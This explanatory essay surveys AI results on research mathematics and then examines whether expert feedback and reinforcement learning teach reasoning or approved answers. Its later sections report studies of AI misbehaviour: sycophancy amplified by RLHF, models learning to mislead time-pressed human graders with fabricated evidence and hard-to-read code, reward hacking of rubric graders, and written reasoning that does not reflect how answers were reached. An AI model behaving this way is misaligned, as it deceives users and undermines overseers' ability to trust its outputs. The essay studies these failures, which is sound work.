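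Another test is to give the same help to a weaker model. If it does nearly as well, the help probably contained most of the solution. The software company Agno gave Gemini 3.7 Flash notes in which GPT-5.6 had recorded what it learned from ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini's score rose from 37 to 96 out of 100. This is a vendor's own experiment, but it suggests that the higher score reflects GPT-5.6's discoveries much more than Gemini's. Retained reasoning and compaction, a different kind of help, brought Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the non-public ones with much the same features. Astra's score therefore required a much better model as well as the harness.

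A weaker model may also fail because it can't use the help, which doesn't show that the stronger model could have succeeded alone. Suppose the weaker model can carry out the right one of the 16 approaches only 10% of the time. It succeeds about 0.6% of the time without the hint and 10% with it, compared with 5% and 80% for the stronger model. If we start with the weaker model and no hint, switching to the stronger model adds about 4 percentage points, and the hint then adds 75. If we give the hint first, it adds about 9 points, and switching to the stronger model then adds 70. Neither order is more correct, because the hint and the skill to carry it out each add little without the other. No single percentage therefore measures the machine's share, and researchers learn more by reporting all four success rates.

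## What research mathematics has shown about assisted and unassisted AI

Mathematicians have begun to test AI systems on problems from their own research. The answers are not in any textbook, but experts can check the proofs. The 2026 tests range from an open contest, where entrants could help their models without disclosing it, to computer-checked runs where such help was impossible.

### Ten lemmas in February

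On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched the *First Proof* project by releasing ten lemmas from their own research (Abouzaid, 2026). Lemmas are small theorems that serve as steps towards larger ones. Each had a proof of at most five pages that its author had not published. Entrants had about a week to prove the lemmas with AI before the organisers released these proofs. The rules barred people from giving a model mathematical ideas or urging it to continue. But entrants ran their own systems, and the organisers neither verified that they had followed the rules nor graded the answers. Mathematicians discussed the submissions in an online forum.

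The organisers also tested AI models on the problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed. The models failed on problem 1 even though an archived copy of organiser Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of its proof.

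OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. After comments from the organisers and others, the company accepted that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, which left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) calls the human supervision "limited" and lists what it involved. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

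The suggestion to retry a strategy is a mild hint. The model had already found the strategy, and the person only judged that it was worth another try. On a hard problem, that judgement may save days spent on approaches that fail. OpenAI says it asked for fuller explanations to make the proofs easier to check, but a model that has to expand a weak step may also repair it. The company published examples meant to simulate these exchanges, not a full record, so outsiders can't work out how much each exchange contributed. It conceded that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

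Google entered Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, in FirstProof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Aletheia repeatedly writes a proof, checks it and corrects the faults it finds. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) claim that it solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) without human intervention. They based this claim on the majority opinion of expert assessors, who disagreed only about problem 8. Google published the raw prompts and outputs, which makes its claim easier to examine than OpenAI's. However, Feng and colleagues belong to the team that built Aletheia, and other experts inside Google helped with the evaluation.

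*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later examined two submissions from Aletheia for problem 7. One was valid, and the other contained a well-hidden fatal error. One valid proof is enough to solve the problem, but someone still had to work out which submission was valid. This check also needed human help. Before asking an AI verifier to find the error, the researchers cut the faulty submission down to its first argument and told the verifier about an assumption that specialists take for granted.

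If all of these proofs hold up, OpenAI and Google together solved eight of the ten problems, with only three in common. The public models had solved two in the organisers' own tests. Better models probably explain part of that gap, but retries, selection and Aletheia's checking loop might also contribute. Nobody ran OpenAI's model without its helpers or gave the public models the same help. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked, once people are involved, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

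### The organisers take over the testing

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of tests, all run by the organisers themselves. Each entry had to be a program that used only publicly available models. The organisers installed it on a fresh cloud computer, gave it ten new problems and collected its answers within 24 hours. Nobody could interact with it while it ran. They then published the code, the logs and every answer, including the wrong ones.

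Only OpenAI and three university teams agreed to these terms, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one standard prompt for all ten problems. The university teams entered harnesses that made public models criticise and revise their own work.

The organisers also took more care over the problems. Contributors agreed not to discuss them with any AI system that might store the conversation, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. The organisers then gave several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, up to 30 minutes on each candidate problem. None of these models solved any of the ten problems on the final list, so the list is probably harder for AI than a random selection of lemmas.

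Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to grade 39 answers, which were labeled with animal names to hide which system had written them. Two or three specialists read each answer. An answer passed if the editors rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of minor revisions. A proof with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone having to check the correction.

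| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil received only nine grades because repeated OpenAI server errors kept it from answering problem 6, which ChatGPT and Moonshot both passed. A technical fault also corrupted part of Momus's run. Some answers were close to the pass mark, so Scientific American credits ProofCouncil with six or seven passes and ChatGPT with four or five.

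Not every harness was worth its price. Moonshot passed the same five problems as ChatGPT at 41 times the price. ProofCouncil, at 27 times the price, passed two that ChatGPT had failed. One was problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, which had taken its human authors four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used a different approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

Other answers were much worse. No answer to problem 4, in geometry, was close to correct. ChatGPT deduced the required result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees often found that the systems proved routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones.

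In Problem 2, human work supplied the main idea even though nobody helped during the test. Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted the problem from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had taken him about four years, on and off, to prove. He thought a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly. ChatGPT, Moonshot and ProofCouncil all passed by translating that proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels, without citing the paper. These results are autonomous because the help came before the attempt, but they are weak evidence that the systems could have found Schwartz's idea themselves.

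Tighter control in June made failures visible. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. In February, entrants could submit only the best of several attempts. In June, each system submitted one answer per problem, with a program making any selection among its internal attempts.

ChatGPT's five passes in June match the five that OpenAI claimed in February, but this doesn't show that the human help in February added nothing, because the models and problems were different. The June problems allowed proofs of up to eight pages, and newer models had already failed to solve them. The entrants also differed, since OpenAI couldn't enter an unreleased model in June and Google didn't enter Aletheia. For the same reasons, we can't use the rise from two correct answers to five to measure how much public models improved in four months.

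### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google had already tried Aletheia on a much larger collection. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists hundreds of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks which remain open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) describes a run on 700 of those marked as open. An AI checker first narrowed down the answers, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new.

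The run settled the status of 13 questions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that for five of them, Aletheia's solutions seemed to be new, and for the other eight, it found solutions in existing papers. Many other answers were technically correct but mathematically empty, because Aletheia had misread the question or exploited ambiguous notation. The hardest part for the experts was finding out whether someone had already published a solution.

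*From Solvers to Research* explains why it would be wrong to divide 13 by 700 and report a success rate of about 2%. The 13 combine new proofs with successful literature searches, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 questions were open; at least eight were not. The number of new proofs is also uncertain, since Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions.

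"Semi-autonomous" is a fair description of this work, because people decided which proofs were worth reporting but did not guide the proofs themselves. Feng and his co-authors also warn that the right specialist could have settled most of these questions, which had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

### Open problems without human guidance

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, complained at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians about the quality of the evidence on AI and research. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he objected that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't say what they spent. He also objected that mathematically skilled users may have steered the model, and that parts of a solution may already have been in its training data. Bloom and Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, add that companies rarely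 test different models on the same problems.

Their benchmark deals with most of these objections. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered among the hardest and most interesting on his site. A human proof of any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models could search an offline library of 476,000 papers but had no internet connection. No person guided them, and no expert had to judge the proofs.

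A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom were unusually strict in their accounting. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the run, but they left it out of the score because it went over budget. They had set the budget using an older model's prices, since OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's. When they later recalculated, they found that this disproof had cost $405.

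That third conjecture was the first on Bloom's list, and Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best earlier construction had brought that fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, however small, because some large enough set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*.

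Adamczewski and Bloom then ran more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra settled five of the 68 in at least one attempt, but the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in only one of three. It made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly keep the five separate from the benchmark score of two, because people chose to spend more on some problems than on others.

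These are the clearest autonomous results in research mathematics so far. They show that models can contribute to serious open problems without a mathematician feeding them ideas. People chose the conjectures, and Bloom reviewed the formal statements that the benchmark's software had produced, but neither task required knowing how to solve the problem. The low score may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget while translating it into Lean. Still, 63 of the 68 conjectures remained open after all the attempts.

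Expert guidance doesn't always help. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, describes an attempt to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry known as the Hartshorne conjecture. Astra failed with an expert's guidance but succeeded without it in 20 hours when it ran inside Pharos, a software harness that imitates a research group. This is one selected case, and Liu's team built Pharos, but it shows that an assisted run may understate what a model can do with better software.

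### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Liu reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. These figures address one of Tao's objections, because they show readers that the model failed on most of the problems it tried. But they don't give a success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and about half of the manuscripts had no verification at release.

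Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That is only about 2% of the total, but people had had little time to read them. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI checking system from his own group, found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts. He presents these as examples, so they give a minimum number of faulty papers, not an error rate.

The only author listed on the manuscripts is "OpenAI", but this doesn't make the results autonomous. Someone had to choose the 4,000 problems and set up the runs, and we can't tell from the author listing whether anyone guided the model or picked out promising attempts. The withdrawals also show how much work remains after a model has written a proof. If one specialist spent a week checking each manuscript, 722 of them would take about 14 years.

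### Scales of autonomy

Labels such as "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" are less useful when people mean different things by them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0, the AI is a tool that performs the calculations or searches a person asks for. At level 2, it combines several scientific tasks, but people control the research and intervene repeatedly. At level 4, it forms its own subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad field that people have chosen. At level 5, it also identifies important problems and invents new concepts without human intervention.

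These levels describe how much people intervene, so they have to be reported separately from how well the system performs and how much its discoveries matter. A system that helps a mathematician prove a famous conjecture could be much less autonomous than a program that proves trivial theorems unaided, and still be far more capable.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, has a less demanding scale of autonomy. At its highest level, a researcher provides an idea and a plan, and an agent works on them for hours or days while the researcher occasionally reads its reports and changes its priorities. OpenAI's work in February, in which people suggested strategies for the model to retry, would fit this level quite well, even though First Proof's rules barred people from prodding the model.

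None of the tests in this section comes near level 5, because people chose every problem or collection of problems. This gap is larger than it may seem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. An AI system might be able to produce these, but these tests wouldn't show it.

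### Who deserves credit for a joint proof

A thought experiment by Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, shows why these distinctions matter. In May 2026, he wrote on his blog about a new result he had obtained from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The work took less than two hours and involved no human help, according to The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD level math research*. The model had extended a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, who looked over the argument and thought it correct.

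Gowers imagined a mathematician who solves a major problem in a long exchange with a language model. The mathematician gives useful guidance, but the model has the main ideas and does all the technical work. Gowers doubted that we would regard the result as a major achievement by the mathematician.

His answer fits the way mathematicians usually assign credit. A supervisor who suggests a problem and comments on drafts doesn't normally claim the student's theorem. But guiding a model may take considerable skill. Gowers expects people who have solved hard problems to be better at using AI, just as good programmers get more from AI coding tools. If most people couldn't have got the proof from the same model, the guide deserves some credit, though perhaps the kind we give a good supervisor.

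The thought experiment also assumes that we know who had the main ideas, which can be hard to settle in practice. A person who tells the model to return to an abandoned strategy may have been the only one to see its value, even though they didn't invent it. And if finding the right question is the harder part of research, as Litt suggests, the person who asked it may have contributed more than the model that answered it.

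Liu instead assigns credit by contribution to human understanding of the mathematics. He ranks the people who build the AI tools far below those who solve problems with them, and ranks highest those who understand the solution and explain it to others. Bloom did some of this explaining when he recast Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. However, Liu's ranking leaves out the model, and contributing to understanding is different from discovering a proof, so Bloom can deserve credit for the explanation without having any claim to the disproof.

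Other mathematicians may deserve credit along with the user and the model. Most of the argument that the systems used to solve Schwartz's problem came from Schwartz. When OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

One way to deal with this is to say who did what. *From Solvers to Research* describes a paper that grew out of Aletheia's work on a problem of Erdős and Ronald Graham. That paper credits the original solution to Aletheia and the rest largely to interaction between people and AI. Readers can then judge the solution as Aletheia's own work and the rest as joint work.

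The question became more pressing on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Liu, Alpöge released a short explanatory note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. Lean can check the proof, but a record of their conversations could help to show whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it. For an informal round that began in June, First Proof's organisers asked entrants to submit such a record, a complete transcript that specifies what people contributed.

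## Whether expert feedback teaches reasoning or approved answers

A transcript can show what a mathematician told Claude during a proof, but not what Claude had already learned from human feedback. On the route view, such feedback teaches models to reason. It might instead teach them to write answers that experts approve. That skill would earn similar grades in training but be much less useful on new problems.

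### How approval becomes a reward

In RLHF, the reward model's scores, *r*, predict which of two replies raters will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Training infers the scores from the raters' choices, using r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose a user believes that dominoes can cover the strip of length ten in 84 ways. Reply A agrees, and reply B explains that the answer is 89. If 60% of raters prefer A, perhaps because it is friendlier, the reward model learns to score A 0.41 points higher. The true number of coverings isn't in the formula, so it affects the scores only if it affects which reply the raters choose.

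Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model agreed with the user's mistake 20% of the time before training. With a β of 1, the score gap of 0.41 points raises that to 27%. With a β of 5, it rises to about 65%. But if 60% of raters had preferred the correction, training with a β of 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

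Raters don't have to prefer the truth in most comparisons, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. If the formula fits their choices, the reward model will score corrections higher on average. This is a good argument for paying experts, who may reject a serious error almost unanimously.

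Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Corrections therefore scored higher on most questions, but a model trained on these reward models would still learn to agree with many users who are wrong. The laboratories' own reward models may be better or worse.

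### When graders can't check the answer

An early experiment suggested that RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

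After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The students approved 29.6% of wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards. Approval of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general chatbot ratings. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried.

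In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. For more than 85% of the questions, the training software had cut the passage too short for the model to work out the answer. The reward model was not given the passages. When Fluri and his colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. But they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

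Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that many companies cut long texts to save computing, and that real raters can't check a long article in the time they have. The second point fairly describes much paid rating, but it doesn't make the figures reliable, because a model that can't see the evidence can only learn to sound right.

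The increases in mistaken approvals are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. But the dispute suggests that an expert's knowledge helps only if the expert also has the time and material to use it. A data company that cuts the time for each task may be paying for knowledge that its experts are too rushed to use.

### Scoring well on a rubric

Rubrics should make checking easier, because the grader marks specific points instead of overall quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works when the grader is a language model. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models check the marks it received.

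With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned medical marks early in training and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21%.

But better grading didn't fix the rubrics. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

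Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics' weighting as an explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including desired content, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. The rubric for the domino proof has the same weakness, since a proof could earn all four points and still include a false remark about longer strips.

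Software generated these rubrics, so experts might write better ones. But HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, also gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain. The judges were language models too, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

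*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately produced the same kind of gaming by planting known biases in a judge. In real training nobody knows the biases in advance, but developers can look for them by having a second, stronger judge mark the same answers, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. If the first judge's marks rise much faster than the second's, the model is probably learning to exploit the first judge's biases.

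### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A verifiable reward avoids most of this, because the answer 84 fails the check however persuasive the argument for it is. But training on such rewards might only make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

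Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held for mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

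With that many attempts, a model may guess the correct number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results show the same pattern, and few programs pass a full set of tests by luck.

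Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. A small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every *k*. Worked examples can therefore teach a model something that a reward for correct answers did not. These solutions came from a model rather than from experts, but the result gives laboratories a reason to keep buying experts' worked solutions as well as problems with checkable answers.

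*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on where a model's strategies come from. The researchers tuned models on examples that reasoned forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or a mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then extended the models' ability from problems with two to five steps to those with six to nine. The models trained on only one strategy levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards). The model trained on both learned to use whichever suited the problem, but both strategies were already in its examples.

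The hint that picked one approach out of 16 showed that choosing well among known strategies can help a great deal. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that several studies have recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by letting the trained model choose the next word at a few uncertain points in the base model's solution. That would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning had taught the model a whole new way of reasoning.

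Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can add ability. ProRL claims that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve each one within 64 attempts. Most of the early gains came from putting answers in the required format. But when the researchers restarted training after progress had apparently stopped, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, so better formatting can't explain all of the improvement.

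Both sides could be right, because a model can know every step of a solution and still have almost no chance of putting them together. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly a quarter of the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The model could already make each decision correctly some of the time, but anyone who tested it on the problem before and after training would say it had gained an ability.

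The model can't learn this from the reward on the ten-decision problem, because practically every attempt fails. But on a problem with only three such decisions, the base model succeeds once in 64 attempts, which is about the lowest success rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered useful. The model can improve on such problems and then move on to longer ones. Someone has to find or write the shorter problems, so human help may be what allows reinforcement learning to go beyond the base model.

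*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of this debate, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. To settle the matter, researchers would need trained models that solve problems the base model still fails after a very large number of attempts. They would also need to test this on larger models, since Yue and colleagues drew their conclusion from models far smaller than today's leading ones.

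### How far practice on expert tasks carries over

Greenblatt's case relies partly on transfer. Studies from 2026 do find it, mostly on tasks that resemble the training.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a single training pass through 1,700 coding tasks built by experts improved a model's first-attempt success on all six outside tests. Four of these tests were released after the researchers collected their data, so the training tasks can't have been copied from them. One contained jobs lasting several hours, unlike anything in the training.

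*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports a gain of 8.4 percentage points on the AdvancedIF test from about 1,000 expert examples of complicated instructions. Other researchers created the test, but it also measures instruction following and uses rubrics, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics.

*QUBRIC* (2026) trained a model using only instruction-following requests and rubrics, then tested it on other kinds of work. Its average score on three tests was 6.3 points higher than that of a version tuned only on examples. The largest gain, 8.9 points, came on a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

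The researchers also tried other training for comparison. Practice in following automatically checked formatting rules added only 0.3 points, and practice in mathematics added nothing, so reinforcement learning in general can't explain the improvement. The mathematics result also counts against the idea that strong training in one demanding subject improves reasoning everywhere, at least for this model and these tests.

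Studies of science training support the same conclusion. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model that practised on questions about scientific documents improved most on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and less on mathematics. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that science training raised accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA from 33.5% to 38.8%. That part has 198 questions, so the model answered only about ten more correctly, and some of that gain could be luck.

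AI models can sometimes write the rubrics instead of experts. GPT-5 and Gemini wrote some of the rubrics in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Models trained with the paper's rubrics on 1,000 to 3,000 tasks beat others trained on 16,000 to 90,000, including on tests of expert reasoning. This supports Greenblatt's expectation that AI will take over much of the work of producing data. But the models that write such rubrics may have learned partly from earlier expert data, and their rubrics may share the weaknesses that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

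*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which trains models in a simulated workplace, argues that the models' skills transfer to other tasks because the training tasks are realistic, vary in difficulty and come with expert rubrics. If this is right, laboratories can get more from a small amount of careful expert work than from a large amount of routine labelling. The explanation is plausible, but researchers would have to remove these features one at a time to find out which matter.

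Gains of five to nine points are useful, but they don't make a model trained in one profession competent in another. They fit a view between Greenblatt's and Depue's, in which expert data helps with related work but distant fields still need their own data. Larger models may transfer more, but laboratories rarely publish the comparisons needed to check.

### Right answers with wrong written steps

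A model that does well on unfamiliar problems may not have solved them the way it describes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discusses several experiments on whether reasoning models reach their answers through the steps they write out.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on problems with solutions and the steps a formal solver took to reach them. Some of the models learned instead from steps unrelated to the problem they were paired with. These models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike those in training. The models trained on correct steps sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, describes a similar result with Llama and Qwen models, which answered questions better after training on incorrect steps than on correct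 ones.

Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning steps. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60% of the steps in leading open models had very little effect on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the experiments with wrong working, compares a model's written steps to mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks they help the model retrieve something close to a solution from its training, and that their meaning matters little. This is a hypothesis, and the experiments allow another. Each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to answer, so the network could be doing useful reasoning that the text doesn't describe. The results therefore show that readable steps are unreliable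 evidence of how a model got its answer, but they don't show that it didn't reason.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the critical research because it relied on obsolete models, and says the company's model reasons as a human would. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind its May 2026 proof about unit distances. The researchers who spoke to Quanta accepted that results from small open models may not apply to the best commercial ones.

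These findings matter more for training than for finished proofs, which a specialist or Lean can check however the model found them. A reward for the final answer, like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, doesn't directly train a model to write steps that match its computation. Paying experts to grade the steps may not solve this, because a model could learn to write steps that experts like while finding its answers in some other way. The experiments with incorrect steps also raise doubts about whether it helps to have specialists write out their thoughts in a chatbot's style, although nobody has repeated those experiments on a frontier model with real expert data.

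A safer test is to change the problem and see whether the answer changes correctly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues found that models could score well on visual puzzles by using surface features instead of the intended idea. A similar check on the domino problem would forbid flat pairs from lying next to each other, reducing the number of coverings from 89 to 41. A model that has memorised the usual answer will get this wrong, however well it explained 89.

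## What continued human help means for the pace of progress

A model that has learned only to write approved answers needs experts' help again with each new kind of problem, while one that has learned to reason may not. This difference affects how fast AI can improve. Many forecasts of rapid progress assume that AI will take over the research that produces the next models.

### How a small human share limits speed

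Suppose a research project takes ten days, and two of those days are spent on work only a person can do, such as choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the other eight days' work ten times faster, the project takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two days, so the speed-up cannot exceed five times.

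More generally, if a fraction *h* of the original work still takes human time and the rest runs *s* times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these speed-ups:

| Human share (h) | AI's part 10 times faster | AI's part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
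| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If humans do 20% of the work, making AI's part 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Cutting the human share to 5% then raises it to 16.8 times. Once AI is fast, the pace of progress depends mostly on how much of the work still needs humans.

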